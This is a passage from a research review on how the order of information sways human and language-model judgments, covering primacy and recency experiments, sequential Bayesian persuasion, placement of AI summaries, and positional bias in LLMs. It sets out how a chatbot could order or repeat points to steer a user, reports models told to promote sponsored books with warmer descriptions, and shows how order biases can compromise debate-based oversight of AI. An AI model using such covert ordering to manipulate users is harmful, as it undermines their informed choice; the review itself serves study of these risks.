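A Bayesian would finish at 50% in both columns. The neutral items cause much of the reader's deviation from 50%, since without them the reader would finish at 60% or 40%. Under this mechanism, a writer could strengthen the effect of a good opening by following it with neutral background and leaving the objections until later.

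*Leader-Driven Primacy* (Carlson, Meloy and Russo, 2006) tested whether the order of product information could determine which brand people chose. In the first study, people chose between two equally attractive brands and tended to choose the one that the opening information favoured. The paper calls this leader-driven primacy because early information affects the choice by creating an early favourite, or leader. The second study found the same effect when one brand was inferior. It also found the effect in people who weren't asked to name a leader along the way, so being asked can't have caused it. In a third study, encouraging people to consider one brand at a time reduced the effect. Bond and colleagues report that roughly 70% of participants chose the brand that the order favoured.

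In a larger experiment, swapping two facts changed which option students tended to choose. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, gave students pairs of risky options, each described by five facts. Some students, for example, imagined gambling at a state fair, while others imagined being a physician choosing between treatments or a mayoral candidate choosing between light-rail plans. The first and fourth facts were strong evidence for different options, and the researchers swapped them at random. When the first fact favoured an option, 65% of students chose it, compared with 38% when the first fact favoured its rival.

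That 27-point difference is typical of this research. DeKay's (2015) review, *Predecisional Information Distortion*, puts the usual swing at 20 to 30 points or more. Miller and colleagues estimated that a little over half of the effect of order on choice came from the distortion of later facts. This estimate is tentative because they measured the distortion but did not vary it independently. They suggest the rest could come from differences in attention or memory, among other things.

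Someone reading a chatbot's answer can look back at earlier points, but participants in most of these experiments could not. Miller and colleagues' second experiment, with 214 students, compared a group that could still see all the earlier facts when a new one appeared with a group that had to rely on memory. The group that could look back distorted new facts by 1.08 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the other group. Rereading the first fact seems to have strengthened the preference it had created. But the first fact affected both groups' final choices about equally. Miller and colleagues suggest that some people who could look back reconsidered once they saw all the facts together, although the evidence for this is mixed.

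These results are hard to reconcile with the belief-adjustment model, which predicts recency when people judge a short series item by item. Miller and colleagues asked for a judgment after every fact and found primacy. Part of the reason may be that their facts left more room for interpretation than the cards in Sarnoff's experiment. People can see a card's color whichever deck is ahead, but someone who reads that a gamble has a 26% chance of winning has to decide how much that matters. This can't be the whole explanation, because the criminal evidence in Qiao and Lagnado's study was also open to interpretation, and people who judged it piece by piece showed recency.

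Doctors may also respond differently. DeKay describes one study of physicians that found recency and another that found no order effect. He suggests that the procedure might explain the recency. Physicians answered one question after the first three items, but two or three after each of the opposing items that followed, which may have made the later evidence more prominent. Even so, someone who had seen primacy in students choosing backpacks could easily predict the wrong direction for doctors making a diagnosis.

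### Putting the persuasion before the facts

In the experiments described so far, the first item was a fact about the options. *How persuasive messages can influence behavior without awareness* (Russo and Chaxel, 2010) used advertising instead. Students chose between two beach resorts, Club Zephyr and Club Helios, after reading five passages of about 100 words each, which the researchers had rewritten until they favoured neither resort. Some students also watched an award-winning commercial for each resort, either before or after the passages. The researchers expected the Zephyr commercial to appeal more to students planning a spring break.

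Among students who saw no commercials, 49% chose Zephyr, while 68% of those who saw only the commercials preferred it. If the passages were neutral, reading them after the commercials should have diluted that preference, but 68% of the students who did this (30 of 44) still chose Zephyr. When the passages came first, 52% (23 of 44) chose it. Russo and Chaxel conclude that the commercials appealed to viewers directly and, when they came first, also made neutral facts look like support for Zephyr.

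The evidence that order changed people's choices is fairly weak. The two groups differed by 16 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points in the other direction to 36 points. The ratings of the passages give clearer support. On a nine-point scale, students rated the passages as favouring the current leader by 1.02 points when the commercials came first and 0.41 when they came last. But the reported test seems to treat each rating as independent, although each student gave several, so this result is probably less precise than reported.

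Students divided 100 points among the two commercials and the five passages according to how much each had mattered to their choice. The commercials received 19.2 points when they came first and 18.9 when they came last. If students had noticed that the commercials were affecting how they read the passages, the first figure should have been higher. Students also thought the commercials would matter more to a typical student than to themselves.

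A chatbot could use the same sequence by opening with an enthusiastic recommendation and then giving a balanced list of facts. A user who checked the list would find nothing wrong with it. But the commercials used music and film to create a mood, and a paragraph of text might not give an option as much of an early advantage.

### When a sequence works better than one message

Economists have studied a more general version of this problem, in which a sender chooses what a receiver will learn in order to lead them to a particular belief or action. The sender can't lie about the results, but can choose which tests to run and when to stop. If the receiver follows Bayes' rule, the sender gains nothing by spreading the information over several messages, because a single message could produce the same beliefs with the same probabilities.

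Azrieli and Das (2026), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, prove that this changes for several kinds of biased receiver. Their main example is a cautious reader who moves only part of the way to the belief that Bayes' rule recommends:

$$\text{new belief} = \alpha \times \text{old belief} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{Bayesian belief}$$

The bias $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the reader moves half of the way. Suppose such a reader starts at a probability of 0.5 and receives one item with a likelihood ratio of 4 and one with a ratio of 1/4. If the favourable item comes first:

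- Bayes' rule recommends 0.8, so the reader moves to 0.65.
- The unfavourable item would take a Bayesian from 0.65 to 0.317. The reader moves half of the way there, to 0.484.

In the opposite order, the reader's belief falls to 0.35 and then rises to 0.516. A Bayesian would end at 0.5 in either order. As in the belief-adjustment model, the later item has slightly more influence because the first item leaves it more room to move the belief.

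This reader is cautious and averages two probabilities, so the order of the evidence can change their conclusion. The reader in section 1 was also cautious, but showed no order effect because they gave every new item half its weight by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio.

A difference of 3 points would rarely change a decision, but it grows with the number of items. With section 1's likelihood ratios for the six items about the migraine tablet, the cautious reader would end at 0.39 after the benefits-first answer and 0.61 after the risks-first answer. Someone who wanted this reader to take the tablet should put the benefits last, which is the opposite of what leader-driven primacy would suggest. Russo and his co-authors covered both possibilities by putting their best attribute first and their second best last.

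Repeating a message also shifts this reader's belief. If a message proves that a claim is true, a Bayesian becomes certain and learns nothing from hearing it again. The cautious reader moves from 0.5 to 0.75 the first time and to 0.875 the second. A sender who wants the reader to believe the claim can therefore send good news twice and bad news once. If good and bad news are equally likely, the reader's average belief ends at 0.5625, even though every message is true. If the sender sent one message in either case, the average would stay at 0.5.

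In another of their examples, a prosecutor wants a conviction from a cautious judge, who starts with a 25% belief that the defendant is guilty and convicts at 50%. With the best single test, the prosecutor gets a conviction a third of the time. If that test proves the defendant innocent, a Bayesian judge would be certain of it, but this judge still sees a 12.5% chance of guilt. The prosecutor can then keep ordering tests that occasionally point to guilt by mistake, until enough of these mistakes eventually produce a conviction.

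This power has limits. In the example of the repeated message, no strategy can raise the reader's average belief above 0.75, however many messages the sender uses. The benefit also depends on the reader updating after every message. If the reader combines everything correctly and applies the caution only once, at the end, a sequence has no advantage over a single message. A chatbot user who waits until the end of an answer before changing their mind might read this way.

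The sender may also want exactly what the receiver wants, a case Azrieli and Das consider. A very cautious receiver might never act on a single message, even when it establishes which action is best, and repeating the message would help them make a better decision. Similarly, a chatbot may mention a drug's most serious risk several times because the patient underreacted at first. So if a sequence changes someone's beliefs more, that doesn't show that it harms them.

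### What the sender has to know

Azrieli and Das assume that the sender starts with the same belief as the receiver, knows the receiver's bias, and can calculate the receiver's belief after each message. Russo and his co-authors knew which attributes participants liked because the participants had already revealed their preferences. A writer without this knowledge might open with a pill's low price when the reader cares only about side effects.

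The writer must also know how the reader updates. A reader who distorts evidence to favor the leading option and a cautious reader who moves only half of the way need opposite orders, so a wrong guess would push the reader away from the intended conclusion. The result also depends on how close the reader is to changing their decision. Raising their belief that a tablet will suit them from 0.39 to 0.61 will change the decision of someone who takes it when it is more likely than not to suit them, but not that of someone who wants to be 80% sure.

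An academic competition tested how much a good model of the person helps, using rewards instead of evidence. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the teams, explains the rules. People chose between two options over 100 rounds. Competitors tried to make them favour one option, but could control only when each option's 25 rewards became available. Some schedules were fixed in advance, and others adapted to the person's choices. The team's first idea was to put the target option's rewards early, to create a primacy effect. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports that the most successful approach used quantitative models of how people choose, and that this worked better than relying on general psychological principles. Learning from rewards is different from reading arguments, but the result suggests that putting the best point first is only a rough way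 to influence someone.

A language model could gather some of this knowledge during a conversation. A user asking about a migraine tablet may mention that they drive for a living, that a friend recommended it, or that they are tired of trying new treatments. These remarks show which points are likely to matter most to the user and which way they are leaning. The model can also see from each reply which points the user accepted, and choose the next one accordingly. This makes it more like Azrieli and Das's sender, who can wait for each result before choosing the next message, than like someone writing a leaflet. A chatbot with access to earlier conversations might know even more. None of these studies tests whether a language model can learn enough from such clues to choose an effective order.

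Other features of conversation make ordering harder. A single question may reveal almost nothing about what the user already believes, and a reply such as "OK, thanks" doesn't show how far that belief has moved. Users can also interrupt the sequence by asking about something else. In three studies of consumer choices, Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013, *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*) found no tendency for people to seek information that supported the option they were leaning towards. If chatbot users behave similarly, their questions will often bring up points that a persuasive model would have left until later. But users may still interpret the answers in favour of the option they are leaning towards.

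If the options are evenly matched, a model might not need to know much about the user to change their decision. Miller and colleagues did not tailor their orders to individual students, but in all five kinds of decision they studied, opening with a strong fact increased the share who chose the option it favoured. The rewarded ordering described in section 1 could therefore arise without the model estimating any particular user's beliefs. The order would still fail with users who respond differently, as the physicians in DeKay's review seem to have done.

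## Does the placement of AI-written text change what readers think?

A few recent experiments have varied where people see text written by a language model. Researchers chose the placement in all of them, so the results concern human readers and don't show how models choose to arrange an answer. The two most direct experiments changed where an entire summary appeared on a page.

### Amazon's summaries, before and after the reviews

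Amazon shows shoppers a language model's short summary of a product's customer reviews. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if people read this summary before or after the reviews.

They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, participants first read Amazon's description. Some then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and others read the reviews first. After each of the three stages, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it on five-point scales.

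The reviews were real, and either all favourable or all unfavourable. The researchers created a favourable and an unfavourable summary of each product by editing Amazon's own summary by hand, reversing its judgments and keeping its structure. For example, one version described the camera's autofocus as fast and the other described it as slow. Every participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, which agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

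Wang and colleagues mainly measured how far a rating moved immediately after a source appeared, counting movement in that source's direction as positive. On average, the summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points and purchase intent by 0.61. To test for an effect of order, the researchers pooled the shifts from summaries and reviews, and found that they were larger when the summary came first, by 0.250 points for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent. They took this as support for anchoring, by which they meant that final judgments align with whichever source people see first.

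Nearly all of the difference came from the summaries; reviews moved people about equally far whether or not they came first. In a separate analysis of the summaries alone, the effect of coming first was 0.503 for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent. These figures are almost exactly twice the pooled ones, as we would expect if the pooled analysis averaged effects of this size with zero.

Unfavourable summaries account for most of it. The coefficients from that analysis imply the following shifts in attitude for someone with an average prior rating:

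| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Favourable | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Some of this asymmetry may come from the rating scale, which stops at five. If the product descriptions had already left people fairly positive, a favourable summary could not raise their ratings much.

A summary can also matter less in second place because it condenses customer reviews, so someone who has just read some reviews learns less from it. A careful reader should give it less weight because of this overlap, which section 1 describes. Distrust of AI probably contributed too, since one participant wrote "I listen to people over AI." Neither explanation requires readers to favor a source because it came first.

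### Did the first source win?

An order effect is a difference in the final judgment, so the shift after each source doesn't measure it. Suppose a favourable summary raises someone's rating from 3 to 4, and unfavourable reviews then lower it to 2. The summary caused a sizeable shift, but the person ended up agreeing with the reviews.

The pooled coefficient means that the shifts from both sources are about 0.25 points larger when the summary comes first. If the sources conflict, these increases push the final rating in opposite directions and cancel out, so the coefficient also can't show which source had more influence.

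The published coefficients do allow a rough estimate of the final ratings. Participants rated the first source before they knew what the second would contain, so a conflict could only change their response to the second. Averaged over both orders, conflict increased the shift from the reviews by 0.67 points and the shift from the summary by 0.08. About half of the participants saw each source first, when conflict could have no effect, so the increase among those who saw it second must have been about twice as large. When the sources conflict, the estimated changes in attitude are as follows, with movement towards the summary's side counted as positive:

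| Order | Shift from summary | Shift from reviews | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary first | +0.89 | −1.73 | −0.84 |
| Reviews first | +0.47 | −1.06 | −0.59 |

People ended up siding with the reviews in both orders, slightly more so when the reviews came last. The difference of about a quarter of a point is in the direction of recency, the opposite of anchoring, and gives no sign of primacy. But it is too small and too roughly estimated to establish recency, because the calculation ignores sampling error and the original analysis's adjustment for earlier ratings. When the sources agreed, the total shift, calculated the same way, was 1.27 points with the summary first and 1.36 with the reviews first, so order made almost no difference.

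The belief-adjustment model predicts both results for people who judge after each item, as these participants did. A table of final ratings split by order would be a much better test than this reconstruction.

Placing the summary first could still matter a lot on a real page, because a shopper can stop after one source, whereas everyone in the experiment had to read both. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in Google's results are less likely to click on the links below it. A shopper who reads an unfavourable summary and leaves is about 1.5 points more negative, and has seen no reviews to correct the impression. This effect depends on order but isn't strictly an order effect, since people who stop at different points have seen different evidence.

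Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by how much each had helped them decide. In about 28% of cases they ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite error in only about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

That may well be true, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. When a summary comes first and the reviews agree with it, the summary gets credit for most of the change in opinion because much of that change happens before participants read the reviews. Someone who then calls the reviews more helpful, perhaps because they confirmed the summary with specific complaints, isn't necessarily mistaken about their own thinking. Asking which text was more helpful is also different from asking which had more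 influence.

### The top or the middle of a search page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which participants gave their opinions only after seeing the whole page. The 2,004 participants, all adults in the United States, each saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral.

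Most participants also saw a 100-word summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, either at the top of the page or in the middle. The researchers had told the model to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary used only information from the twelve results. A control group saw the results without a summary.

Average attitudes on a six-point scale, where higher is more favourable, were:

| Summary | At the top | In the middle |
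|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 3.89 | 3.74 |
| Harms only | 2.92 | 3.17 |
| None | 3.43 | 3.43 |

Both kinds of summary had more effect at the top, by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.25 for harms. The two differences were jointly significant, and placement explained about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes that other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = .004), compared with 5.2% for having a summary at all. Tested separately, only the difference for harms was significant, but the two differences were too similar to give good reason to think placement matters more for harms.

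Placement did not significantly affect people's intentions to consume the product or their support for regulating it. The paper suggests that position may matter less when people consider more consequential questions. But the effect on attitudes was so small that a slightly smaller effect on intentions would have been hard to detect, even in a sample this large.

Slightly more people read the summary when it was at the top, but this explains little of the difference in attitudes between placements. Among those shown the benefits summary, 78% said they noticed and read it at the top and 72% in the middle; for harms, the figures were 77% and 75%. The benefits summary raised attitudes by 0.31 points when it was in the middle, or about 0.43 for each person who read it. Another 6% of people reading it would add less than 0.03 points, compared with an observed difference of 0.15. For harms, the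 extra readers would account for about 0.01 of the 0.25-point difference. These estimates rely on people's own reports of what they read, and about a fifth of all participants were wrong about whether their page had a summary.

So there is some evidence of primacy among people who judged once, at the end. Readers who saw the summary first may have interpreted the twelve results to fit it, much as the commercial in section 3 influenced how students interpreted the neutral facts they read afterward. But the summary was a one-sided digest of a balanced page, so moving it changes when readers see the slant, which is different from changing the order of the evidence within an answer.

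### Options, speakers and points

No published experiment appears to have shown some people a chatbot answer with the pros first and others the same answer with the cons first. The closest experiments change the order of the options in a recommendation or the speakers in a debate.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot, which displayed its suggestions in a row that users could swipe through. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book if position had no effect. When the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% chose one. Hardly anyone could identify which books the system had promoted.

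In another group, the sponsored books had the same position, but the researchers also told the model to persuade people to choose them, and the share rose to 61.2%. Placing a book first therefore raised the share by about 7 percentage points, and changing what the model wrote about the books raised it by another 34. The models gave sponsored books longer and warmer descriptions and attached caveats to the others. Even the 7-point difference could be worth a lot of money to a bookseller. The experiment tested which option people see first, so it doesn't show what happens when a chatbot rearranges the reasons for and against a single book.

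Debates come closer to that. In a proposed method for supervising AI systems, two models argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models argue about who was guilty in a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns giving three speeches each, and 369 people each read one debate from start to finish before giving a verdict.

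Readers were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of the time when right and 59% of the time when wrong. This looks like a strong primacy effect, especially since the second speaker always had the last word.

The weakness is that there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where the accuser spoke second may have been harder. If that explains the result, those stories would have had to mislead most readers even without an order effect. This is possible because the researchers chose the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. The very low p-value was calculated as if the 369 readers provided independent evidence about order,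 but the number of stories matters at least as much here.

Liu and colleagues' second result adds little independent support to their first, because it largely measures the same preference for the first speaker in the same four stories. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon. Readers agreed with that side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second.

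One kind of rewriting, which the researchers call anchoring, changed where one side's argument used information that the debate had already introduced. This moved verdicts towards that side by 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 20.4). The rewriting also changed the style of the speeches, so even a clear result would not have isolated the effect of order.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the stories. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated a scientific or technological topic, one arguing for a true claim and the other for a false one. In each round, both wrote at the same time and saw only the earlier rounds, so neither speech replied to the other and the researchers could swap their order without making them incoherent. They produced every debate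 in both orders, 200 in all, to cancel out position effects. Their main results concern whether debate makes people more accurate, but the same materials could show how much the order of identical arguments matters to a human judge.

### Predictions for an answer and for a conversation

Without a direct test, the best available guide is response mode (section 2), meaning whether people judge after each item or once at the end. What follows is inferred from the belief-adjustment model, not from studies of chatbot users.

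Take the six sentences about the migraine tablet again, with the same strengths and sensitivities as in section 2. A chatbot could send them as one answer, as two messages of three sentences each, or as six separate messages. Suppose the reader forms one judgment per message, and responds to a message of three similar points as if it were one item of their average strength. The model then predicts these final beliefs that the tablet is right for the user:

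| How the six points arrive | Benefits first | Risks first |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Two messages | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Six messages | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Presenting the benefits first raises readers' opinion of the tablet in a single answer but lowers it in a conversation. The two-message and six-message conversations contain the same evidence, so the size of the recency effect depends on how many times the reader stops to judge it. Qiao and Lagnado's experiment is consistent with this, since they detected a recency effect only among people who judged the evidence piece by piece.

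Readers judge a message that mixes benefits and risks only once, so its first point should have the most influence, even though the last message should have the most influence in the conversation as a whole. If so, a chatbot trying to persuade the user to take the tablet would discuss the risks early in the conversation and open its final message with a benefit.

The prediction for a single answer is in one respect less certain than the other, because the first row of the table assumes simple evidence. A medical answer is often complex for the patient, and the model then predicts recency even if the answer is short. However, the search-page experiment found slight primacy and the debate experiment found what may be strong primacy, both with complex material. Primacy is therefore the better guess for an answer that someone reads through before deciding, particularly a long one. Single answers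 can move people enough for this to matter. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) varied the detail and confidence of answers but not their order, and people switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases.

For conversations, the main uncertainty is whether people form a new judgment at every turn. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked about politics with models that tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted seven turns on average and were more persuasive than a static message. But the researchers compared opinions after the conversation, so we can't tell whether participants revised them along the way. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tracked people's acceptance turn by turn in conversations that included a second AI agent. Acceptance rose noticeably in the third turn, when that agent gave in to the persuasion.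 So people can report a changing opinion during a conversation when asked, though being asked may be what makes them form a judgment at every turn.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) studied web searches on debated topics. It found that most of the change in people's attitudes happened after their first query, and it suggests primacy as a possible reason. This doesn't clearly contradict the prediction of recency, because the finding has the same problem as the shifts in the Amazon experiment. People may move most at the start because that is when most of the information is new to them, and a large first shift doesn't show that the first results would still carry more weight after later ones disagreed.

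Research on leader-supporting distortion poses a more serious challenge to the belief-adjustment model. The students Miller and colleagues tested were swayed more by the earlier facts, even though they gave a judgment after each one. If chatbot users behave like those students, putting the benefits first would help the tablet in all three rows of the table. Sending the same six sentences in each of the three ways would distinguish between the two accounts, because only the belief-adjustment model predicts that the better order reverses depending on how the sentences are sent.

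## Does the order of a model's sources carry over into its answers?

A language model with no aim to persuade could still present evidence in a slanted order by carrying over the order of its sources, which would be accidental ordering in the terms of section 1. Suppose a chatbot looks up the migraine tablet, and the search engine lists the manufacturer's page, which describes the benefits, above a regulator's notice about the risks. If the model gives more weight to the first page, it might judge the tablet more favourably, devote more of its answer to the benefits, or put them first. Only the last of these affects the order of the answer. With the pages reversed, the same model might have done the opposite.

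Many experiments test whether input order changes a model's judgment. A few test whether it changes what a summary covers, and hardly any track where each input point appears in the answer.

### Recency in criminal cases

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, in either order. The models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or after each block. Wojciechowski and co-authors had already tested the same cases on 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

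The people and both models showed recency, giving higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. The average difference in points was:

| Who judged | One rating at the end | A rating after each block |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The mix of cases varied slightly between conditions, so the smaller figures are approximate. Even so, GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. The extra rating increased recency in all three, which fits the human experiments in section 2, where stopping to judge tended to favour later evidence. In GPT-4o, but not in people, it also raised the final rating of guilt whichever side came last.

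Bessis and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect with three separate instructions, which told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from the details of the case. With GPT-4o, only the instruction to reason carefully clearly helped, reducing an order effect of about 1.5 points by 0.32. Across both models, the benefits were small and inconsistent. However, the models had to reply with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning first. A chatbot that discusses the evidence before answering might behave differently.

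The effect was smaller in GPT-5.2, but a comparison of two OpenAI models is too narrow to show that the problem is fading as models improve. OpenAI has also released several models since GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, by Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, found stronger position biases in newer models than in their predecessors. It also tested whether it matters if a model gives its judgment as the evidence comes in or only at the end, and found that many models diverged from people, with biases in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with the study of criminal cases, where an extra rating changed the order effect in the same direction in models and people.

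### Primacy in scientific evidence and short instructions

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, from October 2026, found primacy instead. In its test, a model reads up to 16 experimental results and states the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, for example that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain line of cancer cells. The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to make better forecasts. One, which they call the classifier, outputs a probability directly instead of writing text.

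The classifier had a primacy effect of 1.01 decibans (a logarithmic unit for likelihood ratios), which is the same as multiplying the odds by about 1.26 and would move a belief from 50% to 56%. It made the most accurate forecasts of any model in the study, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but had the largest primacy effect of the three trained versions. A model can therefore forecast well on average and still give different answers when the same evidence arrives in a different order. Letting Qwen3 reason in text before it answered reduced primacy by about 0.5 decibans, both before and after the training.

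The classifier was less consistent in how it combined opposing results than in how it handled their order. When it was given a supporting result together with a matched result against the hypothesis, their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by 4.16 decibans, or a factor of about 2.6 in the odds. Which results a model receives together may therefore matter more than their order.

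The label on a source can also matter more than its position. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google, two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and made it choose one of the words. In some tests, one text was an official guideline and the other a recent team update. Models can be biased toward a word whatever the context, so Fitch ran each pair of words in four versions, swapping the order of the texts and the word each recommended. Averaging across the four versions cancels out this bias.

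Gemma favored the word recommended first in all ten of Fitch's test conditions. The effect varied about fivefold with the wording and was largest when the two texts were identical apart from the recommended word. In the cleanest comparison between labels and position, coming first raised a word's chance of being chosen from 50% to 57%. Coming from the team update raised it to 74%, an effect about four times as strong on the log-odds scale Fitch used.

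Fitch used only 13 pairs of project-management terms in very short prompts, so the ratio might be quite different for a chatbot reading full web pages. But if it is similar, a regulator's notice about the tablet dated last week could outweigh the manufacturer's page above it.

### When the model has to pick a winner

Developers often use language models to judge two texts against each other, and the order of the texts affects these verdicts too. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models each compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to choose one of the two, swapping the order changed the verdict in 24% of pairs for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

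These rates don't show whether a judge favours the first summary (primacy) or the second (recency), or whether it favours either position at all. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict in half of all pairs, so a high rate could also mean that the judge can barely tell the summaries apart.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to distinguish cases where models use order only to break ties from cases where order distorts their judgment. They asked three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, to choose between CVs of similar quality, or between paint colours for a child's room. The same model tended to choose the first option (primacy) when both were good and the second (recency) when both were weaker.

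With output randomness turned down, the models chose the same position in at least 98% of colour comparisons within each level of quality. When Yin and colleagues allowed more randomness and repeated the comparisons many times, they found a real preference between colours in eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level. In those eight, position had been hiding a preference rather than just breaking ties.

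To explain how this can happen, Yin and colleagues imagine a model that scores one option 5 and another 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. It always chooses the first option, even when the second scored higher before the addition. A chatbot that chose between two migraine treatments in this way would probably argue for its choice. The order of its sources would then affect its conclusion, and the user could not correct for this by reading the whole answer carefully.

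### Why position affects a model

Part of the explanation is the way language models process text. Most are transformers, which represent each word by drawing on the words around it through a process called attention. As MIT News explains, engineers often use a causal mask, which lets each word draw only on those before it. The first page in the tablet example can therefore affect how the model represents the second, but not the other way around. This asymmetry could produce primacy.

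Models also use positional encodings, which mark where each word stands in the text. Some encodings weaken the connection between distant words, which favours the text just before the answer and would produce recency. *Beyond Semantics* found that the balance of primacy and recency in a recall test differed from model to model. The models became worse at recalling sequences when the researchers disabled induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier match for the current text and copy what followed it.

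The effect of order also depends on the length of the input. Researchers have often found that models make least use of information in the middle of a long input, but later studies have not always replicated this. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) found in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that the pattern changes as the input fills more of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. An effect measured with two short documents may therefore be weaker or reversed in a chatbot that has been given thirty web pages.

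Training data could add to these effects. A news story usually opens with its main point, so a model that learns to summarise news stories will learn to rely on their openings. That habit could mislead the model when it summarises a customer review that starts with praise and ends with a serious complaint. The experiments described here don't measure how much training data contributes.

### From reading to summarising

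A model's preference for some positions in its input affects users only if it changes what the model writes. The clearest evidence that it can comes from Ma (2025), *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised every set in all six orders, with instructions to write a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly. Each article appeared equally often in each position, so differences between the articles can't explain any effect of order.

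The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. The difference was 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity on which identical texts score 1. Position explained 4% to 7% of the variation in scores. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ significantly. This primacy effect occurred despite the instruction to be fair. But position had no significant effect on two other measures, shared wording and whether the article supported the summary's statements. Ma did not test whether readers of the different summaries would reach different conclusions.

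Order can also affect which groups of people a summary represents. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which models summarised tweets grouped by dialect. The summaries could favour whichever group came first.

Two other studies found no such pattern. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles in four orders. Order had no significant effect on the summaries' quality or political fairness, which the researchers measured in five ways, including the balance between sentences of different political leanings. This may be compatible with Ma's result, because the models were different and a summary could borrow more of its content from the first article without changing the proportion of its sentences that lean left or right.

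The other study used much longer lists. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 public comments about US tariffs or how AI had changed people's lives. Another model scored how well the summary represented each comment, and the scores did not consistently rise or fall with the comment's position in the list. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but according to its appendix, position was not a major source of bias.

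That test could easily have missed a small effect. The scores correlated with human judgments at only about 0.48, and the researchers averaged them over groups of twenty comments, which would hide an advantage for the first two or three. A single comment among 1,000 also has little chance of dominating a summary, far less than the first of two or three web pages that a chatbot reads.

### What the 5.94% figure measures

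Another estimate of primacy in summaries comes from Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, a version of the paper on bias in model-written content that section 1 mentions. They divided each source text into three equal parts and measured how similar the summary was to each part. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that resembled the beginning more than the middle by a margin of over 0.05:

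$$\text{primacy score} = \frac{\text{number of summaries with } B - M > 0.05}{\text{number of summaries}}$$

Here $B$ is a summary's similarity to the beginning of its source, and $M$ is its similarity to the middle. For example, a summary with $B = 0.86$ and $M = 0.80$ would count as biased, but one with $B = 0.84$ and $M = 0.80$ would not. Alessa and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 media interviews. The score ranged from 4.0% to 7.6% and averaged 5.94%.

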